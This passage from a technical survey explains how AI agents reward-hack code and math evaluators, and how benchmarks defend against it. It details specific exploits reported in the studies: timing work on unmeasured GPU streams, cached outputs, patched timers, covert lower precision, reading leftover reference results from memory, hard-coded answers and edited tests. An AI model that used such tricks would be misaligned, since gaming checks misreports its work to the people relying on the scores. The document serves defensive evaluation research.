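SOL-ExecBench, which Nvidia released in March 2026, gives the most detailed account of these hacks. Lin and colleagues extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models and had AI agents optimize a varied sample of them. Some agents reached high speedups by exploiting ambiguities in a problem's definition, so the team removed those problems. Of the remaining 245 problems, 235 are public and 10 are reserved for a competition.

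The agents also exploited the evaluator. Lin and colleagues group these hacks into three families: concurrency, stored state and changes to the environment.

Concurrency hacks move work to a place the timer doesn't cover. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. If the timer measures one stream and the candidate puts its calculation in another, the measured time covers little more than submitting the work. Agents also used background threads in the same way. In a more elaborate case, a program recorded GPU operations so that it could replay them quickly. The recording pass did the calculation and produced the right output, but the recording left out the kernel, so the timed replays did nothing.

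The evaluator can prevent much of this by waiting for the whole GPU to finish before it stops the timer. Lin and colleagues add such waits, count the active threads and forbid candidates from using more than one stream. The ban also rules out some legitimate programs that use several streams to run independent operations at once. Lin and colleagues consider this acceptable because large language-model kernels usually gain little from multiple streams.

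Stored-state hacks, such as returning a cached output, exploit the repeated runs that accurate timing requires. The candidate has to recognize the input, and checking the input's memory address takes the least compute. Making a fresh copy of the input for each run may not prevent this, because memory managers often reuse a just-freed block, so the new copy can have the same address as the old one. SOL-ExecBench therefore moves the data by 256 bytes on every run within a large reserved block.

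Changing an input's address doesn't change its values, so a candidate could still recognize the input by reading a few of its numbers and return a saved output. That output would be correct, so checking the outputs of timed runs wouldn't expose the reuse. To catch it, the evaluator would have to supply new values in at least some timed runs and check those outputs against new reference results. Gao and colleagues have an optional second correctness trial that generates fresh inputs and shifts every floating-point input by 0.01, but their standard leaderboard test doesn't use it.

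Another stored-state hack returns an object that looks like a finished array of numbers but postpones the calculation until the evaluator compares it with the right answer, after the timer has stopped. Both benchmarks reject such objects by accepting only PyTorch's standard tensor type.

The third family, changes to the environment, includes replacing the timing functions in memory and using less precise arithmetic than the problem requires. A program can convert 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones, calculate faster and convert the result back. The output has the right format but less accurate values. Lower precision usually doesn't bring the run time below the floor, so the evaluator has to detect it by tightening the numerical tolerances. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision in some problems if the result stays within those tolerances. For those problems, the floor should use the compute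 rate of the fastest permitted format, or it might flag legitimate candidates.

The evaluator rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Type of hack | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter numerical tolerances |
| Tampering with timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Comparing the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
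| Work hidden on other streams | 100 | 2.5% | Ban on multiple streams |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Copied inputs, shifted addresses and an LLM judge |
| Other types | 29 | 0.7% | Thread counts, repeated correctness trials and an LLM judge |

The last row is the total minus the four main types. Reduced precision accounts for 44% of the rejections, so a check only for impossibly short run times would miss much of the problem. Lin and colleagues don't report how many submissions finished below the floor, or how many hacks each defence found by itself. They have a person review any candidate before it becomes a new scoring baseline, because they expect new hacks to appear.

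Some submissions also contained precompiled machine code stored as text, which hid the real program from source review. The run-time checks still apply, since the program still takes time to do its calculation and produces an output. Gao and colleagues leave precompiled code to manual review.

How running times are averaged affects these checks. Tam and colleagues use the median because their measurements vary too much for a reliable mean. But if a candidate skips the work in 60% of its runs, the median is the time of a run that did nothing, while the mean still includes the runs that did the work. Keeping every measurement solves this because the times will form two clearly separate groups.

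### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of this problem came from a program search by the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and then evolved faster versions. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, according to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had cheated the evaluation.

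In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI then acknowledged that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The company also reported other exploits and said it had strengthened its evaluator.

A running-time floor could have shown which of the claims to check first. The largest possible speedup on a problem is the reference program's time divided by the floor. If PyTorch took 200 microseconds for the matrix product in the earlier example, no candidate doing the same operations could be more than 1.5 times as fast. A claimed speedup of 50 would mean a time of 4 microseconds, well below the floor. The limit has to be calculated separately for each problem, because a very inefficient reference program, like some of those in SOL-ExecBench,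 may take more than 100 times as long as the floor, which would make a speedup of 100 possible.

Sakana AI later developed a benchmark called robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Robust-kbench has a stricter evaluator and also tests the backward pass, the calculation that a neural network uses to learn from its errors. A kernel that exploits a weakness in the forward test must therefore also compute the backward pass correctly to pass.

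Other researchers could still use the original kernels, but only after screening them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own results with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If their review found that it gamed the evaluation or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and examined the next fastest, until a kernel passed or none remained. This order makes sense because a hack with a false speedup is likely to be near the top of the list. The researchers did not run the archived kernels, so they relied on the source code for their review and on Sakana AI's own measurements for the speedups.

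### Keeping the reference output out of reach

A candidate can pass a correctness test without calculating anything by exploiting the way GPU programs reuse memory. When a program no longer needs an array, the memory manager marks its block of memory as free but doesn't erase it. The next array of the same size may get the same block, with the old numbers still in it.

Suppose an evaluator runs the reference program, saves a copy of the result elsewhere and frees the original. It then runs the candidate, which requests an array for its output and receives the memory block that held the reference result. If the candidate writes nothing, the array still holds the correct result. An empty kernel, or one that calculates only part of the answer, can therefore pass without any code to locate the reference output.

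Tam and colleagues prevent this by keeping the reference output in its original block until the comparison is complete. Because the block is still in use, the memory manager can't give it to the candidate:

```
expected = reference(input)     # this block stays in use
actual   = candidate(input)     # must receive other memory
compare(actual, expected)
release expected
```

The evaluator must also make sure that free memory holds no earlier copies of the correct answer. If it runs the reference program several times for timing, each run may leave a copy there. The evaluator can overwrite free memory with invalid numbers before it runs the candidate, so that any output the candidate fails to write will be obviously wrong. It can also run the candidate first, as long as the candidate hasn't received the same input before.

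Holding the memory block prevents accidental reuse, but the reference output is still in the same process as the candidate, which could search for it deliberately. Lin and colleagues prepare the reference outputs in a separate process, which keeps the reference program's leftover memory away from the candidate. The outputs still need protection once the evaluator transfers them for the comparison.

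Timing can also detect kernels that skip the work, because an empty kernel takes only as long as its launch. With large arrays, that is less than the minimum time the computation could take. With small arrays, kernels that do the work are almost as fast, so a profiler that counts memory accesses is more reliable.

### Timing the whole system

Most of these hacks depend on a timer that covers only one function. In RealisticTritonBench, Huang and colleagues also time the complete AI system that contains the generated kernel. Its 31 tasks involve PyTorch and two programs that run language models for users, vLLM and SGLang. After the unit tests, a separate client program sends requests to the system and measures the delay before the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer and the average time for each later token.

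The measured time runs from the request to the response, so it includes work on any stream, thread or process. If a kernel hands its calculation to another stream, the system must either wait for the result, which slows the response, or continue with wrong numbers, which should reduce the model's accuracy. The benchmark tests accuracy separately. Cached outputs soon cause errors because the system calls the kernel thousands of times with changing data and uses the results immediately. The client is a separate process, so the kernel can't replace its timing functions.

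These arguments are convincing for the hacks in SOL-ExecBench, but they rest on how the system works, not on a trial with planted hacks. One example supports the claim that small numerical errors become visible. A generated kernel added numbers in a different order and rounded them differently from the original. The kernel passed every unit test, but the errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens, and the model got fewer answers right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A kernel that secretly used lower precision could fail the same way.

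A task counts as a success only if the generated kernel does as well as the developers' version on the unit tests, doesn't reduce the model's accuracy and keeps both speed ratios at 0.98 or higher. On average, the five model configurations Huang and colleagues tested passed all the unit tests in 43.23% of tasks but fully succeeded in only 18.71%. The difference shows how much testing a function in isolation can overstate a kernel's value. It doesn't measure reward hacking, because most of the examples Huang and colleagues discuss are legitimate kernels with unnecessary calculations or numerical errors.

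Whole-system timing is less sensitive to real improvements than timing the kernel alone. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, making it twice as fast reduces the total by only 2.5%. For a kernel that accounts for 2%, the reduction is 1%, about the same as the average variation between runs that Huang and colleagues measured. A program search that relied on this score alone often couldn't tell a better kernel from an equal one. The search can instead choose parents by timing the isolated kernel, and a whole-system test can then confirm the few candidates that someone intends to use.

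## Testing on hidden inputs and scoring the result again

A candidate program can do all its work, produce the same output on every run and leave the protected code unchanged, yet still get a false score by exploiting an error in the scoring rule. Reading or timing the code may not reveal the error, because the candidate only has to produce an output that the rule scores too highly. To find such a candidate, the evaluator can score the same output again under a stricter rule, or run the program on inputs that the search has never used.

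### Conditions tested at sample points

The "cheating phenomenon" that Georgiev and colleagues reported came partly from verifiers that tested a condition at only a finite number of points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at every multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1. The function cos(200π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at all 101 points, but it equals −1 halfway between each pair of neighbours. An evaluator that estimates the function's average from the same points gets 1, although the true average is 0.

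The first problem the team tried went wrong in a similar way. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and they scored each candidate by its smallest overlap over a range of shifts. Mathematicians had already proved that this score can't exceed 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score.

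Georgiev and colleagues say they would now limit the search to bounded step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. This works because a finite calculation then covers the whole function. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, and the overlap is piecewise linear in the shift, with corners only where the shift is a whole number of steps. The minimum overlap is therefore at a corner or at the end of the range, so the evaluator needs to check only those shifts. The same setup improved the published bounds on several related problems.

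If the search needs smoother functions, the evaluator can use a limit on their slope. Suppose the slope never exceeds *L* in size and the sample points are *h* apart. Every point is within *h*/2 of a sample, so the function can fall at most *Lh*/2 below the nearest sampled value. If every sampled value is greater than *Lh*/2, the function is positive everywhere. For cos(200π*x*), *L* is about 628 and *Lh*/2 is about 3.1, so sampled values of 1 don't prove that the function is positive.

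An easier fix is to score the winner again on a finer grid. Georgiev and colleagues did this when searching for polynomials whose size varies little around a circle. They used a coarser grid to keep the search fast, then confirmed the results on a finer one. Doubling the number of points would expose the cosine, but a faster oscillation could still score well on the new grid. Sampling at random positions chosen after the search ends makes that much less likely.

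### Tolerances in circle packing

Because computers round numbers, most evaluators tolerate small violations. A candidate can raise its circle-packing score by editing the tolerance, but a search can also exploit the tolerance without changing it. If the evaluator lets two circles overlap by up to *d* and a circle cross a wall by up to *d*/2, every radius in a valid packing can grow by *d*/2. With 26 circles, this adds 13*d* to the score.

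At *d* = 10⁻⁶, the gain is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the gap between published scores of 2.63598 and 2.63599. A candidate could close that gap without improving the arrangement, so scores this close are comparable only if the evaluators used the same tolerance.

The evaluator can remove the advantage by shrinking the circles before scoring the packing. If no overlap exceeds *d* and no circle crosses a wall by more than *d*/2, reducing every radius by *d*/2 gives a valid packing with a score 13*d* lower. The evaluator can also measure the worst violation and shrink the circles only enough to fix it, so that an honest candidate's score barely drops.

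### Scores that no candidate could reach

Sometimes a short proof shows that a score is false. In a valid packing, the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which is 1. The sum of π*r*² over all the circles is therefore at most 1, so the sum of *r*² is at most 1/π. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. Together these give

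(*r*₁ + … + *r*₂₆)² ≤ 26(*r*₁² + … + *r*₂₆²) ≤ 26/π.

The score is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.877, and any higher score is false regardless of the code. An evaluator that relies on a candidate's own reported sum of radii could use this bound to reject the most inflated scores.

The bound is about 9% above the best known score, so checking against it misses smaller errors, such as the gain from a tolerance of 0.01. Other problems have looser bounds. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 non-overlapping unit spheres that all touch a central one, while the proven upper bound is 868. A false claim could therefore exceed the record by 46% without violating the bound.

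A similar bound exists for the tour problem. Every city in a tour has two connections, which together can't be shorter than the combined distances to its two nearest neighbours. Adding those two distances for every city and halving the total gives a lower bound on the length of any tour.

### Exact arithmetic as a final check

A stored floating-point number is an exact fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The errors appear when the computer rounds the results of calculations. An evaluator can avoid them by converting the final packing to fractions and testing it without rounding:

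```
exact_score(circles):
    convert every x, y and r to an exact fraction
    for each circle:
        require r >= 0
        require r <= x <= 1 - r
        require r <= y <= 1 - r
    for each pair of circles:
        require (x1 - x2)^2 + (y1 - y2)^2 >= (r1 + r2)^2
    return the sum of the radii
```

Comparing squared distances avoids square roots, which usually aren't exact fractions. The 26 circles form 325 pairs, so the test takes very little time. It has no tolerance, so it would reject touching circles that rounding in the search may have left overlapping by around 10⁻¹⁶. Subtracting 10⁻¹² from every radius before the test removes such overlaps and lowers the score by only 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

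In the sphere problem, Georgiev and colleagues used the sum of the overlaps between spheres as the score. Rounding often kept this total slightly above zero, but once it was below roughly 10⁻²⁰, they could use known mathematical results to prove that an exact solution existed nearby.

Exact arithmetic is often too slow to use on every candidate. In a problem about where a function and its Fourier transform last change sign, the team tried a fast floating-point verifier, which they call leaky, and a slower one that used fractions. A search can use the fast verifier to choose parents and the slow one to confirm the winners. In a related problem about the density of sphere packings, they had to use fractions and extra precision in the verifier itself.

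A recent result on matrix multiplication used a much larger exact check. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω operations, and the smallest possible value of ω is unknown. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. An earlier theorem had shown that any solution meeting every constraint of a certain optimization problem gives an upper bound on ω. The team wrote a program to look for solutions and used AlphaEvolve to improve it. AlphaEvolve's changes account for about 40% of the gain.

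The search works with nearly 7 million floating-point numbers, and the whole improvement is only 0.00016, so a small numerical error could make it worthless. Dupont and colleagues therefore certified the result in a separate step:

1. They rounded the solution to fractions.
2. They calculated every other quantity from those fractions exactly.
3. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction, rounded in the direction that makes the test stricter.
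4. They confirmed that the constraints still held.

The third step is necessary because most logarithms aren't fractions. If a constraint requires a quantity to be at least log₂3, for example, it is safe to require at least 317/200. That fraction is slightly larger than log₂3 because 3²⁰⁰ is less than 2³¹⁷, which whole-number arithmetic can confirm. One other quantity, a maximum entropy, has no formula, so the team used a proven upper limit for it, which can only make the constraint harder to meet.

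This certificate doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve changed the program. If the evolved program had exploited a rounding error, the exact check would have rejected its result. Others need the solution and the verification code to repeat the check, and Dupont and colleagues were still preparing to release both when they announced the bound.

### Asking the program for a proof

In a search for an algorithm, the evaluator can sometimes require each output to come with evidence, even though it can't certify every future output in advance. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this for SAT solvers in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false values to its variables makes it true. The team's system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and let AI agents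 rewrite whole repositories of code.

Each new solver had to pass two stages before the system measured its speed. The first compiled the code and ran it on 115 simple formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors. The second used harder formulas with known answers. If the solver reported that a formula was satisfiable, it had to supply an assignment, which the verifier substituted into the formula. If it reported that no assignment worked, it had to output a proof in the standard DRAT format, and a separate program checked every step.

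A solver that guesses can therefore give the right answer and still fail the checks. This matters because many formulas have only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the agents tried to predict satisfiability without finishing the search when the team removed the written rules against it. Of 20 cycles without those rules, seven failed and eight produced much slower solvers. In the main run of 70 cycles, the checks caught four solvers with wrong answers or invalid proofs and another 11 that crashed on some formulas.

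The search measured speed only on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, and proofs can't show that a solver will be fast on new ones. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 set. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the official gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331 on the same hardware. This is good evidence that the improvements weren't specific to the 2024 formulas.

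### Inputs generated at scoring time

Unlike fresh random seeds, hidden inputs change the problem that the program has to solve. A basic test generates them after the candidate's code is final:

```
hidden_test(candidate):
    choose a new seed for the input generator
    for each kind of input the user cares about:
        generate several new inputs
        for each input:
            run the candidate in a separate process
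            check that its output is correct or valid
            score the output
            score a known method on the same input
    return both sets of scores
```

Comparing candidates with a known method adjusts for differences in difficulty between inputs. In the tour problem, a legitimate candidate that beat the nearest-city method by 15% on the five original maps should beat it by a similar margin on new ones. A candidate with stored tours would do far worse. Two random points in a unit square are on average 0.52 apart, so on a new map of 100 random cities, a stored tour would be about 52 units long, compared with about 8 for a good tour.

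Zeng and colleagues generate new inputs for the optimization tasks in their benchmark of long programming projects. They also test correctness and speed on different inputs, so a function can't store outputs during one test and return them in the other. In one of the team's attacks, a cache returned stored outputs for inputs repeated within the speed test. This made an encryption function appear 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The evaluator now changes the input slightly on every timed call.

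Some tasks need official test suites, which are public, so an agent could have memorized the answers. Zeng and colleagues add modified versions of these tests. For example, they change the account balances and computation limits in tests for the Ethereum blockchain, which changes the expected results. The evaluator needs a trusted way to calculate the new answers, such as a reference program.

Tour maps are easier to alter. The evaluator can renumber the cities without changing the distances between them. The best possible tour then has the same length as before, but a stored list of city numbers describes a different route. A legitimate method may also return a different tour if it depends on the numbering, so the evaluator should compare average lengths over several renumberings.

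The choice of test cases matters as much as hiding them. In Zeng and colleagues' task on web page layout, a program that always gave the same answer would be right for most elements, so they give credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. They also test interpreters on programs that should end in an error, because otherwise an interpreter that ignored every failed test could pass.

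Hidden inputs also catch honest mistakes. In one attempt at the layout task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but calculated the size of floating elements incorrectly. Only two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. A failure on hidden inputs shows that the program is wrong, but someone still has to read the code to decide whether it is a reward hack.

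### Changing the distribution of GPU inputs

New inputs from the same generator can miss the same bugs as the old ones. KernelBench's standard tests draw many of their numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, so a candidate that works only for positive numbers could pass thousands of new tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests each kernel on four versions of the inputs.

| Hidden inputs | Faults they can expose |
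|---|---|
| Original values | Basic errors |
| Values multiplied by 3 | Overflow and rounding errors that grow with large numbers |
| Values multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow and division by numbers close to zero |
| Values multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive inputs |

The clearest hack involved ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the same shape as the test input. This is correct for positive numbers, and it gave an apparent 374-fold speedup. The negated inputs exposed the hack. Testing other shapes wouldn't have exposed it, because the program used a legitimate kernel for those. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the shapes fixed and change the values. They also consider it legitimate to optimize a kernel for a particular shape.

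A check against the minimum possible running time would also have flagged this kernel. The input holds 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so reading it and writing the result takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU used in the tests. A real speedup of 374 times would mean that PyTorch took at least about a second. Hidden inputs matter more for catching shortcuts that skip only part of the work and still take longer than the minimum.

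Some failures were not hacks. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which loses accuracy. Its error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench and kept each model's fastest correct kernel from five attempts per problem. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard rules to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The hidden tests caused part of this fall, but most of it came from a fairer baseline, in which PyTorch also used TF32, a faster mode for matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips. The old baseline left TF32 off, so a candidate could appear to beat PyTorch just by turning it on. This is also a flaw in the scoring rule, and testing on hidden inputs would not detect it.

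The hidden tests reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup more for single operations, such as ReLU, than for chains of operations. For single operations, they reduced it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90. For chains, the new baseline alone reduced it from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests rejected at least one previously accepted kernel in 35 of the 250 problems.

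Some hacks survived both changes. Zhang and colleagues had two LLM judges read the 453 kernels that still appeared faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. A manual review found that two were legitimate optimizations for particular shapes and four were hacks. That is less than 1% of the 453 kernels, but it is a minimum, because the manual review covered only kernels that both judges had flagged. The team then removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated new kernels for those problems, and the four hacks no longer worked.

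Hidden inputs also can't fix a problem whose answer is the same for every input. Like Tam and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues excluded three problems for this reason. An evaluator can look for such problems before a search starts by running the reference program on varied inputs and checking whether its output changes.

### Metrics the search does not optimise

A measurement outside the score can also reveal a scoring flaw. For example, tracking the share of experts in use would have immediately exposed the failure of the load-balancing program that left most of its experts unused.

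Zhang and colleagues measured peak memory as well as speed and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch. These kernels aren't necessarily hacks, since using extra memory to save time can be a sensible choice, but the speed score doesn't reflect the extra memory use. In a program search, a sudden rise in the score accompanied by an unexpected change in another metric is a good reason to read the candidate's code.

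A metric used to check for reward hacking is most informative while it has no influence on the search. Yu and colleagues withheld the SAT Competition's official speed score, PAR-2, from their agents until after cycle 33 because they worried the agents would find tricks to improve it. PAR-2 is an average running time with an extra penalty for unsolved formulas. At first, the agents saw mainly how many formulas each solver solved, and they concentrated on proving formulas unsatisfiable. Once they received PAR-2 and more detailed timings, they shifted to solving satisfiable formulas faster. Because the agents could now optimize for PAR-2, it was no longer an independent check on the 2024 formulas.

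### How a hidden set leaks

A search can fit a hidden test set through repeated use, even if nobody reveals the set's contents. Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 candidates on the same 100 hidden cases, and each candidate would pass half of all possible cases. If their results are independent, each candidate's measured pass rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best candidate will pass about 66 cases on average, although it is no better than the others. If the search selects that candidate as a parent, it has started to fit the hidden set.

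Detailed feedback leaks the hidden answers faster. If they are 100 yes-or-no labels and the evaluator reports the number correct, a search can recover all of them within about 100 evaluations from changes in the total. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar risk for models that revise their kernels after feedback. A model told which of the four distributions it failed could adjust its output for that distribution without fixing the bug. Reporting only an overall pass or fail reveals less, but thousands of such results can still guide a search.

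Generating new inputs in every round prevents a candidate from fitting particular cases. The evaluator must then score parents and children on the same new inputs, or a child could win because its inputs were easier. A search can still exploit patterns in the generator's inputs, as the ReLU hack did with positive numbers. The four transformations in KernelBench-Verified are now public, so a model could anticipate them. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel and create inputs that test that kernel's assumptions.

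The safest way to get a final score is to reserve a set of inputs that the search never uses, choose one candidate, and run it on that set once. If the user resumes the search after a disappointing result, the next winner needs a new set, because the decision to continue depended on the old one.

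## How accurate the checks are

A check can miss a hack or flag a legitimate program. Recall is the share of hacks that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are hacks. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate programs that the check flags. Researchers have measured these rates mainly on coding agents, which edit files and run tests to solve one task at a time, so the results apply only partly to program search.

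### A test on 173,561 coding attempts

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, at programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns per problem. It could rewrite the visible tests as well as its solution in 71,817 attempts, and the tests were read-only in the other 101,744.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the attempts. Its input was the problem, the final files, the results on visible and hidden tests, and a comparison of the syntax trees of the original and final test files. An attempt counts as a hack if it tampers with the tests, hard-codes outputs, treats the visible inputs as special cases or bypasses the evaluation, even if this doesn't work. The remaining 36,661 attempts had failed the visible tests without changing them, and a simple rule labelled them honest. A person then reviewed 305 attempts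 without having seen the labels, and their judgments matched the labels 97.0% of the time. That person used a language model to help read the code, so the review wasn't fully independent.

Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others. Their main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They calculated the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results, because a detector could otherwise do well just by giving higher scores to every attempt at problems where hacks are common.

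| Detector | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 syntax-tree features | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 features of the solution | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| All 22 features | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B as an LLM judge | 0.672 | 0.995 |

The 15 syntax-tree features describe only changes to the test file, such as how many test cases the model removed. When the model can't change that file, every attempt has the same features, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The other seven features describe the solution. They include the share of visible test inputs and outputs that appear in the solution as literals (values written directly into the code) and whether the solution reads its input. The LLM judge recognized hard-coded answers well but often missed weakened tests.

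These scores may overstate the detector's accuracy. GPT-5.4 was given the same syntax-tree comparison that supplies the 15 features, so the labels and the detector rely partly on the same evidence. The prompts also encouraged cheating by telling the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. In the read-only test set, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment, which makes them easier to detect. When the team removed the encouragement to cheat, the share of hacks fell from 22% to 0.9% with read-only tests. With editable tests it stayed high, at 19.5% compared with 16.3% before.

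### When hacks are rare

A detector with an AUC close to 1 can still miss many hacks if its threshold is set to flag very few honest attempts. The 22-feature detector found 44.0% of the hacks when it flagged 0.1% of honest attempts, 74.6% when it flagged 1%, and 93.6% when it flagged 5%.

Precision also depends on how common hacks are. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are hacks. At 74.6% recall, the detector flags about 75 of the hacks. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest candidates, which adds 99 false alarms. Only about 43% of the flags are right. In general,

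precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of candidates that are hacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. This table applies the formula to the detector's three thresholds.

| Share of candidates that are hacks | Precision at *f* = 0.1% | Precision at *f* = 1% | Precision at *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 43% | 16% |
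| 0.1% | 31% | 7% | 2% |

About 20% of the attempts in the test set were hacks, so the top row is closest to the conditions of the study. A detector with 95% precision there could have much lower precision in a search where hacks are rare. Better recall would hardly help. If one candidate in 100 is a hack, a detector that caught every hack but also flagged 1% of honest candidates would have a precision of only about 50%.

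Low precision may be acceptable if flagged candidates get a closer look, since reading 174 candidates is much less work than reading 10,000. If the evaluator rejects every flagged candidate, the search loses 1% of its legitimate programs. That loss is small unless the false alarms are mostly unusual programs, which are the ones the user most hopes to find.

In *FrogNano*, a study of a small coding agent, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) used much broader text-pattern rules as a first stage. The rules flagged runs in which the agent had, for example, inspected the project's past commits or edited a test file, both of which are common in honest debugging. They flagged 21.3% of runs, and a majority vote of three LLM judges confirmed 2.5% as attempted hacks. It is unclear from the paper whether that is 2.5% of all runs or of the flagged ones, so the rules' precision was either about 12% or 2.5%.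 The rules reduced the number of runs the judges had to review by nearly four-fifths, but because the judges reviewed only flagged runs, their results can't show how many hacks the rules missed.

### Three checks against human review

*EvilGenie* compares hidden tests, detection of test-file edits and LLM judges on the same programs. Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each attempted 154 hard programming-contest problems. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, as hidden tests. People reviewed the submissions that the automated checks flagged.

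Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. The reviewers classified seven of them as hacks and three as heuristics, which work on many of the tests without solving the general problem. The other four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The precision of the hidden tests was therefore 50%, or 71% if heuristics count as hacks.

The benchmark's tables imply that there were 14 known hacks in total, so the hidden tests caught half of them. Three of the seven they missed had failed the visible tests as well, so a program search would probably have scored them poorly anyway. The other four passed every test. One was a correct program from an agent that had edited the test script, and the other three were for problems with faulty tests, which reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty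 tests, and they account for nine of the 14 hacks. Repairing the tests before a search may prevent more hacks than a better detector would catch.

The check for edits to the test files raised six alarms, all for Google's agent. In five cases, the agent deleted the test script after a correct program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it changed the script, which the reviewers counted as a hack although the program was correct. The other 13 hacks all used hard-coded answers, which this check can't detect.

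The best LLM judges did better. On 308 submissions from OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, GPT-5 raised three false alarms and missed two hacks. *EvilGenie* counts 12 hacks among these submissions, although its other tables add up to 11. Assuming 12 hacks, GPT-5's recall was 83% and its precision about 75%. Both misses involved a faulty test case, which GPT-5 couldn't see because it received only the problem and the solution. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on problems with sound tests. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed half of the hacks.

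The sample is too small to rank the better judges, since one extra miss would lower recall by eight percentage points. The reviewers only spot-checked the submissions that no check flagged, so any hack that both the checks and the reviewers missed counts as an honest program. The true recall of all three checks may therefore be lower.

Longer tasks seem to be harder to judge. *EvilGenie* cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found hacks in 18 of 789 runs. METR's judge also missed 16.7% of hacks, but it flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% for the GPT-5 judge in *EvilGenie*. At METR's error rates, a judge checking 789 runs with 18 hacks would catch 15 of the hacks and flag about 35 honest runs, for a precision of 30%.

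### Why LLM judges miss hacks

LLM judges did much worse on TRACE, a benchmark from Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. TRACE has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 268 of which contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to make the hacks subtle, wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them.

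OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read conversations individually and 63% when it compared them in groups. This rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks found. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the macro version averages the F1 for hacks with the F1 for honest conversations. A judge that raised no false alarms on TRACE would score 45% by finding about one hack in eight, and 63% by finding about one in three. A coin toss would score about 50% on data this evenly balanced, so a cautious judge can score below chance even if it raises no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 was an extreme case, with perfect precision but very poor recall when it judged single conversations.

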